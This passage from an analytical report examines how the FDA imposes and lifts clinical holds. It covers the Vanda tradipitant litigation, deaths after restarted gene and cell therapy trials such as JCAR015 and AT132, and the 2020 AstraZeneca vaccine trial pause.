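All of these are short compared with the three and a half years that Japanese utilities typically waited for their first permit. But these figures cover only holds that companies disclosed, and companies have more reason to publicise a restarted trial than an abandoned drug. The share of all holds that are lifted may well be lower than 80 percent.

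Counts of disclosed holds may also overstate the share involving cell and gene therapies. *Reducing The Number Of Clinical Holds On Cell And Gene Therapies* (Kweder and Hilscher, 2024) cites an analysis in which these therapies made up 40 percent of holds but only 2 percent of listed trials. By Pink Sheet's figures, they accounted for 70 of the 495 holds in 2022, or about 14 percent. The analysis may have relied on holds that companies had announced. A small company with a single gene therapy would find it hard to keep a hold from its investors, while a large manufacturer might not mention a hold on one of its many drugs.

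### Stopping part of a trial

About a third of the holds the FDA's drug centre imposed in fiscal 2022 were partial. Under a partial hold, the FDA can let all current trials continue but forbid new ones until the sponsor meets the agency's conditions.

A common type of partial hold stops new enrolment. In a trial of lorigerlimab, a cancer drug from the biotechnology company MacroGenics, four patients had serious safety events, and one of them died from the treatment. MacroGenics paused enrolment and told the FDA, which then imposed a partial hold, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*. Patients already in the trial could keep taking the drug, but under a full hold they would normally have had to stop.

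The case for treating current and new patients differently is that current patients may be benefiting from the drug and have already shown some ability to tolerate it. There is no such evidence for new patients, who may also have other treatments to try. This reasoning is weaker when harm accumulates with each dose, because the patients who have taken the drug longest are in the most danger. Limiting the dose or duration then makes more sense than limiting enrolment.

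The FDA can also place different holds on the same product for different diseases, and lift them at different times. In 2019, Regenxbio's eye gene therapy RGX-314 was on partial hold for wet age-related macular degeneration and on full hold for diabetic retinopathy. Inhibikase's IkT-148009 was on hold for two brain diseases, and the FDA cleared the Parkinson's programme two months before the other programme, so Parkinson's patients did not have to wait for the company to satisfy the agency about the other disease.

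The FDA can let research resume in stages by replacing a full hold with a partial one, but the work it permits may not reveal the danger that justified the hold. Treating people for three months, for example, cannot show what a drug does to people who take it for a year. This problem led to an unusual lawsuit over a partial hold.

### Vanda and the dog study

Vanda Pharmaceuticals was testing tradipitant as a treatment for gastroparesis, a chronic stomach disorder that causes nausea and vomiting. It had tested the drug on rats for six months and on dogs for three, and the FDA allowed a four-week human trial. In April 2018 Vanda proposed to extend treatment by 12 months. The FDA refused to allow more than three months of treatment in total until Vanda had completed a nine-month study in a non-rodent animal.

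Vanda accepted an eight-week extension but asked twice more for 12 months. On 19 December 2018 the FDA imposed a partial hold on the longer trial. Vanda, which also objected to killing dogs needlessly, sued in February 2019, arguing that the agency had given no adequate scientific basis for the hold and had treated non-binding international guidance as a binding rule.

The FDA asked the court to send the case back so that the agency could explain its decision better. Vanda wanted the hold cancelled in the meantime, but the court left it in force (Koblitz, 2019, *A Doggone Shame for Vanda*). The FDA then reached the same decision and gave much fuller reasons. It said that the three-month dog studies had shown signs of toxicity, that two strains of rat had given inconsistent results, and that longer studies sometimes reveal harm that shorter ones miss.

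Judge John Bates ruled for the FDA on 31 January 2020. According to the opinion, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration* (FindLaw), he asked only whether the evidence could support the agency's decision, and courts give agencies the most deference on scientific questions. He found that the FDA's authority for the hold came from its regulation, which requires adequate animal data, and that the agency had justified the nine-month study without relying on the guidance. Vanda also complained that the FDA had never shown that dog studies predict harm in people. Bates replied that Vanda was objecting to the law, which is based on the premise that animal tests are relevant to humans.

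That answer settles the legal question more convincingly than the scientific one. A drug that harms dogs may be harmless to people, and a court that defers to the agency will not find out whether tradipitant is. But the alternative was to look for long-term harm by giving patients the drug for a year, after the shorter dog studies had already raised concerns. Given that alternative and a disease that is not fatal, the FDA's caution was reasonable.

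Vanda did not appeal in time. On 4 December 2025 the company announced that the FDA had lifted a different partial hold on tradipitant, which covered a motion sickness trial in which nobody could take more than 90 doses. According to Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* (2025), the agency accepted that motion sickness is a short-lived response to particular events, not a chronic condition, and therefore dropped its demand for a six-month dog study. The decision did not extend to the gastroparesis trial, and the same reasoning would not apply there because gastroparesis is chronic.

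The FDA lifted the motion sickness hold without the new animal data it had wanted, an example of the clause that lets a trial resume when the sponsor "otherwise satisfies the agency". Vanda persuaded senior officials that the original demand was based on a wrong description of how people would use the drug. Such a correction is legitimate, but it also means a restart can depend on how officials classify a disease.

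### Why sponsors rarely sue

Vanda's two disputes illustrate why companies usually stay out of court. The lawsuit took almost a year and failed. The 2025 review took about two months under an agreement that Vanda and the FDA announced on 1 October, even though leadership changes at the drug centre pushed the target date from 26 November to 5 December (American Pharmaceutical Review, *Vanda Pharmaceuticals Provides Regulatory Update on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness*, 2025). The comparison is not quite fair, because the second dispute concerned an easier question and the two sides had already agreed to cooperate.

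In *Paw Shucks*, a lawyer's commentary on the ruling, Koblitz (2020) noted that her firm had predicted at the outset that Vanda would spend years in litigation and still need the dog study. If a court finds the FDA's explanation inadequate, it can send the decision back, and the agency can then justify the same hold with a better explanation. Vanda could have completed the study's required nine months of dosing in the time it spent on the lawsuit.

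Bates also pointed out that Vanda had not used the quicker route, which was to send the FDA its additional evidence with a written request to lift the hold. The agency would then have had 30 days to answer. Vanda called that step "redundant and pointless" because it expected another refusal. Because Vanda skipped it, neither the FDA nor the judge had to consider the new studies.

A lawsuit can also expose information that a company wants to keep private. A law firm representing shareholders who were suing Vanda for securities fraud later asked the US District Court for the District of Columbia to unseal records from the hold case. Vanda and the FDA opposed the request, but in 2021 the court agreed to release some of the documents after Vanda had removed its proprietary information (*Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*). Companies may also hesitate to sue the officials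 who will review their next application.

Suing the FDA may sometimes help. Regenxbio sued in November 2019, claiming that the agency had put its eye treatment on hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA removed the hold in January 2020. The lawsuit may have sped up the decision, but Regenxbio may have been about to satisfy the agency anyway.

### Secret hold letters

The public usually learns about a hold from the company it affects. The FDA does not routinely publish its hold letters, the sponsors' responses or its reasons for lifting a hold. For instance, the explanation of why tradipitant's motion sickness hold ended comes from a press release by Vanda, the drug's sponsor. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its conditions for restarting Three Mile Island Unit 1, and opponents could question the company's witnesses about them.

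Companies' public statements are not a reliable substitute for information from the regulator. When the FDA began publishing its letters refusing to approve drugs in 2025, it said that companies leave out its calls for a new safety or efficacy trial about 40 percent of the time. Those letters come at the end of a drug's development, and nobody has produced a similar figure for holds, but companies have the same temptation to leave out bad news about a hold.

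Former FDA chief Joshua Sharfstein wanted the agency to disclose why it had put COVID-19 vaccine trials on hold and what data led it to lift the holds, according to Citeline's *Transparency On COVID Vaccine Clinical Holds Needed, Sharfstein Says*. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (2026), a consumer group, has argued that the FDA should acknowledge which experimental products it is reviewing. That would make it easier to release information about holds, because even the existence of an application can currently be confidential.

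The main argument for keeping hold letters secret is that they may describe how a company makes its drug or which experiments failed, and competitors could use that information without having paid for the research. Companies might also tell the FDA less if they expected the information to become public, although the law already requires them to report serious safety problems. In a small trial of a rare disease, details of an injury could identify the patient.

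In a related dispute over its reviews of pending applications to extend the approved uses of drugs, the FDA argued that disclosure would discourage frank discussion among its staff, confuse consumers and contribute to false advertising. The judge doubted the first claim, partly because the agency must publish its reviews whenever it approves a new drug, according to the Department of Justice's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. FDA* (2023). Consumer confusion is a more serious concern with holds, since patients might abandon a useful treatment over a problem that the sponsor resolves within weeks. But a company's incomplete account can confuse them just as much.

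Removing confidential passages, as the court did with Vanda's records, would address many of these objections, though it takes time and can go wrong. In April 2026 the FDA paused publishing rejection letters after an unnamed company complained that earlier letters had revealed confidential details, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026). The agency released 14 more in July and has proposed a rule to strengthen the policy's legal basis, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* (2026).

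The FDA could publish a short notice about a hold instead of the whole letter. The notice would state what the agency had stopped, the safety reason for stopping it, and what had changed by the time the trial resumed. Manufacturing details and patients' identities could stay secret. The case for such a notice is strongest when a drug has injured someone, because people deciding whether to join the resumed trial need to know why the FDA now considers it safe enough.

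Other sponsors could use the information too. The FDA has complained that because companies keep rejections private, others repeat the same mistakes in their own applications to sell drugs. Those mistakes mainly waste the company's time and money, but a mistake repeated in an early trial can injure participants.

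## Deaths and injuries after holds were lifted in gene and cell therapy

A mistaken restart is especially hard to undo in gene and cell therapy, because doctors usually cannot remove the treatment once a patient has received it. In at least three programmes since 2016, patients died after the FDA lifted a hold that followed earlier deaths. In a fourth programme, investigators found masses on patients' spines within months after a hold ended.

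| Treatment and disease | First harm | Main change | Length of hold | Later harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JCAR015, leukaemia | Three deaths from brain swelling, 2016 | One chemotherapy drug dropped | 5 days | Two deaths from brain swelling, 2016 |
| AT132, a muscle disease | Three deaths after liver problems, 2020 | Lower dose | About 6 months | One death after liver problems, 2021 |
| Pfizer's gene therapy, Duchenne muscular dystrophy | One death, 2021 | A week in hospital after treatment | About 4 months | One death, 2024 |
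| RGX-121, Hunter syndrome | Brain tumour in a patient given a related treatment, 2026 | More MRI scans | At most 3½ months | Masses on five patients' spines, 2026 |

### Juno's five-day hold

JCAR015 was a CAR-T therapy, in which a laboratory modifies a patient's own T cells, a type of immune cell, to attack cancer. Doctors return the modified cells after chemotherapy has reduced the patient's existing immune cells. The developer, Juno Therapeutics, was testing JCAR015 in adults whose acute lymphoblastic leukaemia had returned or resisted other drugs. The FDA had stopped an earlier trial in 2014 after two patients died of cytokine release syndrome, a runaway immune reaction. The Hospitalist notes that the agency lifted that hold after Juno changed the dosing and the rules on who could enrol.

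In May 2016 a patient in the next trial, ROCKET, died of brain swelling (cerebral oedema). *Juno Soars After the FDA OKs Restart of Clinical Trial* (Terry, 2016) reports that neither Juno nor the FDA saw a need for changes, because other factors might have explained the death. Two more patients died in early July, and the FDA imposed a hold on 7 July.

The suspected cause was fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug with known neurological side effects. Juno had recently added it to patients' existing cyclophosphamide and now proposed to drop it. The FDA asked for a revised consent form, investigator brochure and trial protocol, plus a copy of Juno's presentation to the agency, according to The ASCO Post's *Juno Therapeutics to Resume JCAR015 Phase II ROCKET Trial*. None of these required a new experiment. The FDA may take 30 days to answer a sponsor's response, but Inman (2016), in *FDA Lifts Clinical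 Hold on Phase II Trial of JCAR015 in ALL*, reported on 12 July that the agency had already lifted the hold.

Juno's suspicion of fludarabine was reasonable. It had treated just over 20 patients, and about a third had received the drug, according to BioCentury's *19-28z CAR T cells* (2016). If seven of 21 patients had received it, all three deaths would fall among those seven by chance less than 3 percent of the time. But the evidence that patients would be safe without fludarabine was much weaker, since a treatment with a true death rate of almost 20 percent could still produce no deaths among 14 patients.

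Two of the 12 patients Juno treated under the new protocol had died of cerebral oedema by November, Clinical Trials Arena reported. This time Juno itself stopped the trial. Its chief executive announced on 1 March 2017 that the company was abandoning the trial, according to AJMC's *Juno's ROCKET Trial Evaluating CAR T Treatment in Leukemia Patients Shelved*.

### What Juno had missed

In November 2017, Juno presented its own analysis of the deaths. In the patients who died, the modified cells had multiplied unusually early and fast. Levels of IL-15, a protein that makes T cells grow, were high before the infusion and rose further after it. The barrier that keeps fluid out of brain tissue then broke down.

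*JCAR015 Experience Informs Future CAR-T Studies* (Inman, 2017) gives the main risk factors for brain swelling. An odds ratio of 7 means the odds of swelling were seven times as high in patients with the factor as in those without it.

| Factor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fludarabine with cyclophosphamide | 7.25 | 1.14 to 53.98 |
| Two or fewer earlier treatments | 7.24 | 0.72 to 980.23 |
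| Age under 30 | 5.16 | 0.83 to 55.93 |
| Intensive chemotherapy while waiting for the cells | 4.68 | 0.63 to 32.64 |

The intervals are very wide because so few patients had brain swelling. Only fludarabine's interval excludes 1, which would mean no effect, so the analysis supports Juno's original suspicion better than it supports any of the other three factors. Juno was wrong to treat fludarabine as the whole explanation. Its chief medical officer, Mark Gilbert, said that the patients with brain swelling had all or almost all of the risk factors.

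All five patients who died were among 15 whose leukaemia had a particular genetic signature, and 12 of those 15 had severe neurological side effects, BioPharma Dive reported. The mix of T cells in JCAR015 also varied from patient to patient, and severe reactions seemed more common when it had a high share of one aggressive type.

Scientific reviews disagree about what the later deaths showed. *Clinical development of CAR T cells* concludes that they ruled out the chemotherapy as the cause. But *Biomarkers of cytokine release syndrome and neurotoxicity related to CAR-T cell therapy* cites studies in which adding fludarabine raised IL-15 and made the modified cells multiply more. The later deaths showed that such deaths could occur without fludarabine, but the drug could still have contributed to the first three. *The Advent of CAR T-Cell Therapy for Lymphoproliferative Neoplasms* describes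 the precise cause as still unknown.

The death rate may well have fallen after July 2016, from three in roughly seven patients on fludarabine to two in 12 without it, but the treatment was still not safe. Removing one contributing cause is enough only if nothing else can cause the same harm, and Juno had no good evidence that this was true.

Gilbert gave a fair explanation of why Juno did not know more about IL-15 in July 2016. He told Xconomy's *Juno Dissects ROCKET Deaths, Will Aim Better CAR-T at Leukemia* (2017) that the link with IL-15 became much stronger as the company treated more patients, and that no test could measure such markers in real time. Stephan Grupp, an outside specialist at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, also told Xconomy that the cluster of brain swelling was "really unexpected".

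But missing data was a reason to restart more cautiously. The patients' records already included their age and treatment history. Four of the five who died were under 25, so at least two of the first three were. Juno could have restarted with older patients, who seemed to be at lower risk. Longer gaps between patients might also have prevented the fifth death.

Juno eventually replaced the product with JCAR017, which contains two types of T cell in a fixed one-to-one ratio. In an early lymphoma study, 44 of 69 patients had no cytokine release syndrome, brain swelling or other neurological side effects. The FDA approved JCAR017 for lymphoma in 2021. JCAR017 also differed from JCAR015 in several other ways, so its better record does not prove that the cell mix was the problem.

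### A lower dose and a week in hospital

Audentes Therapeutics, owned by the Japanese company Astellas, made a broader diagnosis than Juno had. Its gene therapy AT132 used a modified virus to deliver a working copy of the gene that is faulty in X-linked myotubular myopathy, a muscle disease so severe that many affected boys need a ventilator and about half die in infancy. Three boys died in 2020 after developing serious liver problems, all among the 17 given the higher of two doses. The three were relatively old and heavy, so they had received a lot of virus in total, and they had signs of earlier liver disease.

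The FDA lifted its hold in December 2020, after about six months, and the trial resumed at the lower dose, which was less than half the higher one. Six boys had already received the lower dose and survived. In September 2021 a boy treated at that dose died after his liver also began to fail, and the FDA stopped the trial again.

Six survivors were too few to show that the lower dose was safe. Researchers have since found that the disease itself often affects the liver, which suggests that some boys could not tolerate even the lower dose. Audentes had recognised existing liver disease as a danger in 2020, so it understood the problem better than Juno had, but its remedy was still too weak.

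The link between the two deaths is less clear in Pfizer's case. A young man who could no longer walk died in December 2021 after receiving the company's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys muscle. The FDA lifted its hold in April 2022, and Pfizer required patients to stay in hospital for a week after treatment. The hospital stay would help doctors notice and treat an early reaction but would not prevent one.

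In May 2024 a young boy in another trial of the same therapy died suddenly of cardiac arrest. He had been treated about a year earlier, so a week in hospital after treatment could not have caught the problem. The two patients differed greatly in age and in how long after treatment they died, so the second death may have had a different cause. Pfizer dropped the therapy that year after its main trial failed to show that it improved boys' movement.

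### Regenxbio's two holds in 2026

Boys with Hunter syndrome lack an enzyme, so large sugar molecules build up and damage the brain and other organs. Regenxbio's RGX-121 delivers the gene for that enzyme to the nervous system. A sister product, RGX-111, treats the related Hurler syndrome.

Regenxbio (2026) announced on 28 January that the FDA had put RGX-111 and RGX-121 on hold. A routine scan had found a brain tumour in a five-year-old who had received RGX-111 four years earlier. Preliminary tests showed that DNA from the treatment had integrated into the tumour's genome, and that a gene that can promote cancer was unusually active. None of the 32 patients given RGX-121 had a known tumour, but the FDA included it in the hold because the products and patients were similar and shared the same risk. The company's chief executive, Curran Simpson, objected that they were separate therapies.

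The FDA lifted the first hold on RGX-121. Regenxbio reported in its quarterly results of 14 May that the agency had removed the "partial clinical hold", so the hold lasted three and a half months at most. The January announcement had not described the hold as partial, so the FDA may have relaxed it before lifting it.

The FDA had rejected Regenxbio's application to sell RGX-121, but in June it dropped its view that the company might need a placebo trial, according to *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection* (Gardner, 2026). On 6 August Regenxbio said its new application was on track for the third quarter. On 24 August it announced a second hold, which *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) called the latest of several regulatory setbacks that year.

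MRI scans had found a small nodule or cyst on the spines of five patients. All five had received RGX-121 three to six years earlier, so the restart did not cause the masses. The patients had no symptoms, and radiologists thought the masses were probably benign, according to Regenxbio's announcement. Nobody knows how common such masses are in untreated boys, because doctors do not normally scan the spine in this disease. NeurologyLive's *FDA Places RGX-121 Gene Therapy for MPS II on Clinical Hold* (2026) attributes the discovery to more sensitive monitoring and cautions that a lack of symptoms does not rule out long-term risk.

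The company found the masses because it had expanded its scanning after the hold on RGX-111. The FDA lifted the first hold on RGX-121 before it had the scans that led to the second. It could have required brain and spine scans of every treated patient first. The extra delay would probably have been short, since the expanded scanning produced these findings within a few months. In Belgium, FANC had likewise let two reactors restart before seeing the results of fairly quick tests on irradiated steel. The FDA's decision is easier to defend, because a single brain tumour gave it little reason to look for masses on the spine.

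### Restarts that may have worked

Rocket Pharmaceuticals faced a problem much like Juno's while testing RP-A501, a gene therapy for Danon disease, an inherited heart condition that often kills young men. Rocket had added a new immune-suppressing drug to the patients' preparation, and a patient died in May 2025. The FDA lifted its hold on the trial that August.

Rocket stopped using the new drug, cut the dose of the gene therapy by about 40 percent, and planned to treat the next three patients one at a time, at least four weeks apart. If Rocket was wrong to blame the new drug, the lower dose might still protect patients, and the gaps would limit how many were treated before anyone noticed the mistake. Juno's published changes in 2016 offered no comparable protection against a mistake about the cause.

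Intellia Therapeutics relied more on monitoring. In October 2025 the FDA stopped two trials of its gene-editing treatment for transthyretin amyloidosis, in which a misfolded protein damages the heart and nerves, after a patient developed severe liver damage. The patient died the following month. In January 2026 the agency let the smaller trial resume with closer monitoring of patients' livers.

Neither restart has run long enough to count as a success. The RGX-111 tumour was found four years after treatment, and a gene therapy can stay active in the body for that long.

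### The missing count of lifted holds

JCAR015 is well known because its restart failed. Its 2014 hold gets much less attention, although Juno finished that trial and presented the results. A collection of famous restarts will therefore overstate how often restarts fail. To find the actual rate, researchers would need to count all lifted holds, including those followed by no incident.

There appears to be no public count of deaths and injuries after holds on gene and cell therapy trials were lifted. The sample of 33 holds cited earlier gives the share that the FDA lifted and how long they lasted, but not what happened to patients afterwards. Outsiders cannot easily compile a count themselves, because hold letters are usually secret and some holds never become public.

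A rough calculation shows how much the failure rate depends on which holds are counted. If the FDA's biologics centre had imposed 115 holds a year for a decade, as it did in 2022, and lifted 80 percent of them, it would have lifted about 920. The three programmes with later deaths would be about 0.3 percent of those. But many holds concern missing information or manufacturing problems before anyone has received the treatment. If only 30 of the lifted holds had followed a patient's death, the same three failures would be 10 percent. Undisclosed failures would raise either figure.

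The FDA already has most of the information needed for a proper count. It could publish, without naming products, how many holds followed a death or serious injury, how many patients received the treatment after each restart, and how many of them suffered the same harm. It would also need to report how long doctors had monitored those patients, since a restart with two patients and one year of monitoring provides little evidence about safety.

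### When the disease itself kills

Patients with a fatal disease have a strong argument for a quick restart. In ROCKET, 47 percent of the patients with visible leukaemia went into complete remission, some without full recovery of their blood counts, but median survival was only 8.1 months. Many people who might have joined would die during a six-month hold, which is about the average length in the sample of 33. Someone with no other treatment left could reasonably accept a one-in-six risk of fatal brain swelling for that chance of remission.

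Simpson argued in January that "continued delay means continued neurodevelopmental decline in boys with MPS II" (Hunter syndrome). He had a commercial interest in saying so, but children with the severe form do lose abilities as they wait. The harm comes more slowly than in advanced leukaemia, so a hold of a few months does less damage and waiting for a set of scans is easier to justify.

The argument for restarting quickly also depends on what patients know. If people who joined ROCKET after July 2016 believed that dropping fludarabine had removed the danger, they agreed to a much smaller risk than the one they faced. The argument also depends on patients' other options, and by then Kite Pharma and Novartis were testing their own CAR-T therapies. A failed restart can also leave later patients without the treatment, as happened with JCAR015.

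For patients who have little time and no alternative, the FDA can restart a trial before the cause of the deaths is known. It should then require the sponsor to tell patients plainly that the cause is uncertain and to treat them one at a time, with gaps long enough for the known harm to appear. In ROCKET, these gaps would have delayed treatment for some patients, but doctors could have reconsidered the whole approach after the fourth death.

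## The AstraZeneca vaccine trial pause of 2020

In September 2020 a woman in Britain fell ill after receiving an experimental COVID-19 vaccine developed by the University of Oxford and AstraZeneca. Trials of the vaccine stopped around the world, and authorities in six countries had to decide whether to restart them. Five allowed it within 26 days, while the FDA took 47. These regulators were all judging the same illness, although not independently. In the gene therapy cases only the FDA's decisions mattered, so there was no way to tell what a faster or slower regulator would have done.

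### The illness and an earlier pause

The vaccine uses a chimpanzee cold virus, altered so that it cannot multiply, to carry a coronavirus gene into human cells. By early September about 18,000 people had received study vaccines in the trials. AstraZeneca had also begun a 30,000-person trial in the United States about a week before the pause.

According to KVIA's *Internal AstraZeneca safety report sheds light on neurological condition*, CNN obtained a company report on the case. The report described a previously healthy 37-year-old woman who entered hospital on 5 September, after her second dose, with "confirmed transverse myelitis", an inflammation of the spinal cord that can cause weakness, pain and paralysis. AstraZeneca replied that the diagnosis was preliminary and inaccurate, according to BloombergQuint's *AstraZeneca Denies Vaccine Trial Subject Had Nerve Ailment*. But in *Safety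 and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine (AZD1222) against SARS-CoV-2*, the trials' first efficacy results, Voysey, Clemens and colleagues (2021) reported a case of transverse myelitis 14 days after a second dose, which they classed as possibly related to the vaccine. A committee of neurologists thought the most likely diagnosis was damage to a short section of the spinal cord with no known cause.

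Vaccination stopped at all sites on 6 September, while follow-up appointments continued. AstraZeneca called the pause voluntary and routine for any potentially unexplained illness. The company announced the pause late on 8 September without describing the illness. The next day the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) told a Senate committee that the illness was a "spinal problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Halted coronavirus vaccine study shows ‘no compromises’ on safety, NIH says* (2020).

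Also on 9 September, AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, told investors that the trial had already stopped once, in July, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *AstraZeneca CEO suggests vaccine trial’s suspension is its 2nd, elicits transparency concerns*. A volunteer had developed symptoms of transverse myelitis ten days after a first dose. Further tests revealed previously undiagnosed multiple sclerosis, and an independent panel concluded that the vaccine was not responsible. A July information sheet for volunteers described the case, according to a New York Times article quoted by Hot Air (2020), but the wider public had not heard of it.

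The second illness made the explanation for the first more important, because if the panel was wrong about the July case, two people given the vaccine had developed the same rare disorder. Voysey and colleagues also reported a case in the control group, 68 days after the participant received a meningitis vaccine. Neurologists considered that case unlikely to be related to the injection.

### Six decisions to restart

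One independent safety board monitored the British, Brazilian and South African trials. It reviewed the illness and advised on whether to continue, and Soriot said the company would be guided by its advice, The BMJ reported. Each national regulator decided whether vaccination could resume in its own country. In Brazil and South Africa, ethics committees, which protect research participants, also had to agree. Every country could so keep its own trial paused, whereas Germany could only object when Belgium restarted the Tihange 2 reactor.

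| Country | Restart | Days after 6 September | Who decided | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 12 September | 6 | Safety board and the regulator, MHRA, recommended it | None at first, citing the patient's confidentiality |
| Brazil | Cleared 12 September, vaccination from 14 September | 6 to 8 | Regulator, Anvisa, and the national research ethics body, Conep | Benefits still outweighed risks |
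| South Africa | 15 September | 9 | Regulator, SAHPRA, and university ethics committees | Safety board thought a link to the vaccine unlikely |
| India | Cleared 15 September | 9 | Drugs Controller General | British and Indian safety boards' advice, with extra conditions |
| Japan | 2 October | 26 | AstraZeneca, after discussion with the regulator, PMDA | Regulator supported the safety board's advice |
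| United States | 23 October | 47 | FDA | According to AstraZeneca, all safety data worldwide showed it was safe to resume |

The University of Oxford (2020) gave no medical details when it announced the British restart. It later said the safety board had found the illness unlikely to be related to vaccination. According to Steenhuysen and Taylor's Reuters story, *AstraZeneca may resume US Covid-19 vaccine trial this week*, British volunteers may have read a more cautious account, because a draft of their new consent form stated that there was "insufficient evidence to say for certain" whether the vaccine had caused the illness. These statements are compatible with each other and with the later label "possibly related", because a link can be unlikely without being ruled out. But someone who heard only "unlikely" would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

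Brazil's regulator, Anvisa, instead asked whether the balance of benefit and risk was still favourable. After examining the illness, its possible cause and the rest of the trial's safety data, it concluded that it was, Congresso em Foco reported. A trial can pass that test even if the vaccine caused the illness. This was a sensible standard during a pandemic, when volunteers also faced serious danger outside the trial. The trial data later supported it. Ten people in the control group, one of whom died, had needed hospital treatment for COVID-19 more than 21 days after their first injection, compared with none in the vaccine group.

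Of the six, only India is known to have issued a formal order to stop after the worldwide pause began. On 11 September its Drugs Controller General told the Serum Institute of India, the manufacturer running the trial there, to suspend new recruitment. He revoked the order four days later on condition that the institute screen volunteers more carefully, tell them more in the consent form and watch closely for similar illnesses, according to The News Minute's *Serum Institute of India gets DCGI nod to resume clinical trials* and DY365.

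The first five decisions drew on much of the same evidence and advice, so their agreement was not fully independent. Anvisa used information from the MHRA, the safety board and AstraZeneca. South Africa shared Britain's safety board, and India and Japan also took its advice into account. If that board had misjudged the case, the other countries could easily have repeated its mistake. The FDA did more to check the board's conclusion.

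### Why the FDA took longer

The FDA did not explain the delay at the time. It declined to comment to Reuters, and the journalist Williams (2020) wrote after the restart that the agency had never given its reasons. The best evidence comes from Oxford, and it shows that the FDA looked beyond the one illness. On 2 October a university spokesman told Fortune (2020) that Oxford was still passing AstraZeneca the data the FDA had requested, which covered the COVID-19 trials, the underlying technology and that technology's safety in previous vaccine trials.

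Avindra Nath, a senior neurologist at the NIH, said the agency's "highest levels" were "very concerned", according to KFF Health News' *NIH ‘Very Concerned’ About Serious Side Effect in Coronavirus Vaccine Trial*. The NIH had begun its own investigation but had not yet obtained tissue or blood samples from the patient. Fierce Biotech suggested that American and British officials may have differed because they had access to different information. This is plausible, since the patient was in Britain, but Nath spoke for the NIH, not the FDA.

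Three unnamed sources told Reuters that the FDA wanted to know whether similar side effects had appeared in trials of Oxford's other vaccines, which used modified adenoviruses against flu, Middle East respiratory syndrome and other diseases. Two said the data were in a different format from the one the agency requires, according to The Business Standard's *FDA widens US safety inquiry into AstraZeneca coronavirus vaccine*. The sources said the request did not mean the FDA suspected a problem with those vaccines. Reuters read six published papers on vaccines that used the same chimpanzee virus, and in one trial researchers had reported a serious illness that they judged unrelated to the vaccine. The FDA wanted the raw data because it could reveal side effects that the papers had left out.

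Two of the sources expected the data to reach the FDA around the beginning of October. A draft letter to British volunteers, dated 14 October, said the agency had finished its analysis. British regulators gave Reuters the letter but did not say whether anyone had sent it, and AstraZeneca would not vouch for its contents. If both dates are right, the FDA waited for the data it wanted for more than three weeks of the almost seven-week pause, then took about two weeks to analyze it. The FDA's 30-day deadline for answering sponsors would not have shortened the wait for the data. AstraZeneca and Oxford might have saved more time by preparing the earlier trials' data in the American format before anyone fell ill.

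Hildegund Ertl, a vaccine researcher at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia, thought the FDA was being overly cautious. She knew of no serious illness in any earlier trial of a chimpanzee adenovirus vaccine. But she thought the agency had to be more careful than European regulators because more Americans opposed vaccines and were likely to sue. President Trump had raised the possibility of a vaccine before the November election, and critics feared that politics would override safety. A slow, independent review could have helped ease that fear, but the FDA lost some of this benefit by not making its reasons public.

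The United States also had less to lose by waiting than if AstraZeneca's had been its only vaccine candidate, because Pfizer and Moderna already had large American trials well under way. AstraZeneca's British trial had fewer volunteers left to recruit and many waiting for a second dose, so a long pause would have disrupted it more than the American one.

### What changed for volunteers and for the trial

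No regulator is known to have required a change to the vaccine or its dose. The main changes were to what volunteers were told and how closely doctors monitored them. In South Africa, new volunteers and those due a second dose signed a form that explained the pause. The trial sites had also texted participants about the pause and the restart, according to Daily Maverick's *South Africa resumes Oxford Covid-19 vaccine trial after reassurance on safety* (2020). One of Reuters' unnamed sources said the FDA would require similar information in American consent forms.

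Giving volunteers better information was a reasonable remedy when nobody could identify a cause to remove. It let them decide whether to accept an uncertain risk, though it could not make the vaccine safer.

The South African pause delayed 206 enrolments and pushed some second doses outside the planned interval of 21 to 35 days. The American trial lost almost seven weeks. In mid-September, AstraZeneca also changed its plan for that trial so that independent monitors would first review the results after 75 infections instead of about 40. The company would not explain the change. Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland who was not involved, thought safety was probably a major reason, since a later review would cover more people over a longer time.

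The trials that had restarted sooner produced results first. Using data up to 4 November 2020, Voysey and colleagues found that two standard doses prevented 62 percent of symptomatic infections. AstraZeneca published the first American results on 22 March 2021, using data up to 17 February. The pause could directly account for less than half of the 105 days between those cut-off dates. The American trial had also started months later.

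The American results immediately caused another dispute. OPB (2021) reported that the trial's safety board was concerned that AstraZeneca might have used outdated information that gave an incomplete picture of how well the vaccine worked. AstraZeneca replied in *Update following statement by NIAID on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data* that the interim analysis had followed its plan and that a preliminary look at the fuller data gave consistent results. It promised to publish the fuller results within 48 hours. The dispute was about effectiveness and was unrelated to the 2020 illness, but it is evidence that at least one of the vaccine's safety boards was willing to contradict the company.

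### Whether the longer review found anything

There is no public evidence that the FDA found a danger that other regulators had missed. The University of Oxford's *Global clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccine resume* (2020) said the agency had "reached the same conclusion" as regulators elsewhere. AstraZeneca's *FDA authorises restart of the COVID-19 AZD1222 vaccine US Phase III trial* reported that the FDA had reviewed the safety data from all the trials and found it safe to resume. Both organisations wanted the trial to restart, and the FDA's own analysis is not public. The agency may have found minor problems that neither organisation mentioned, but a serious one would probably have led to stricter conditions.

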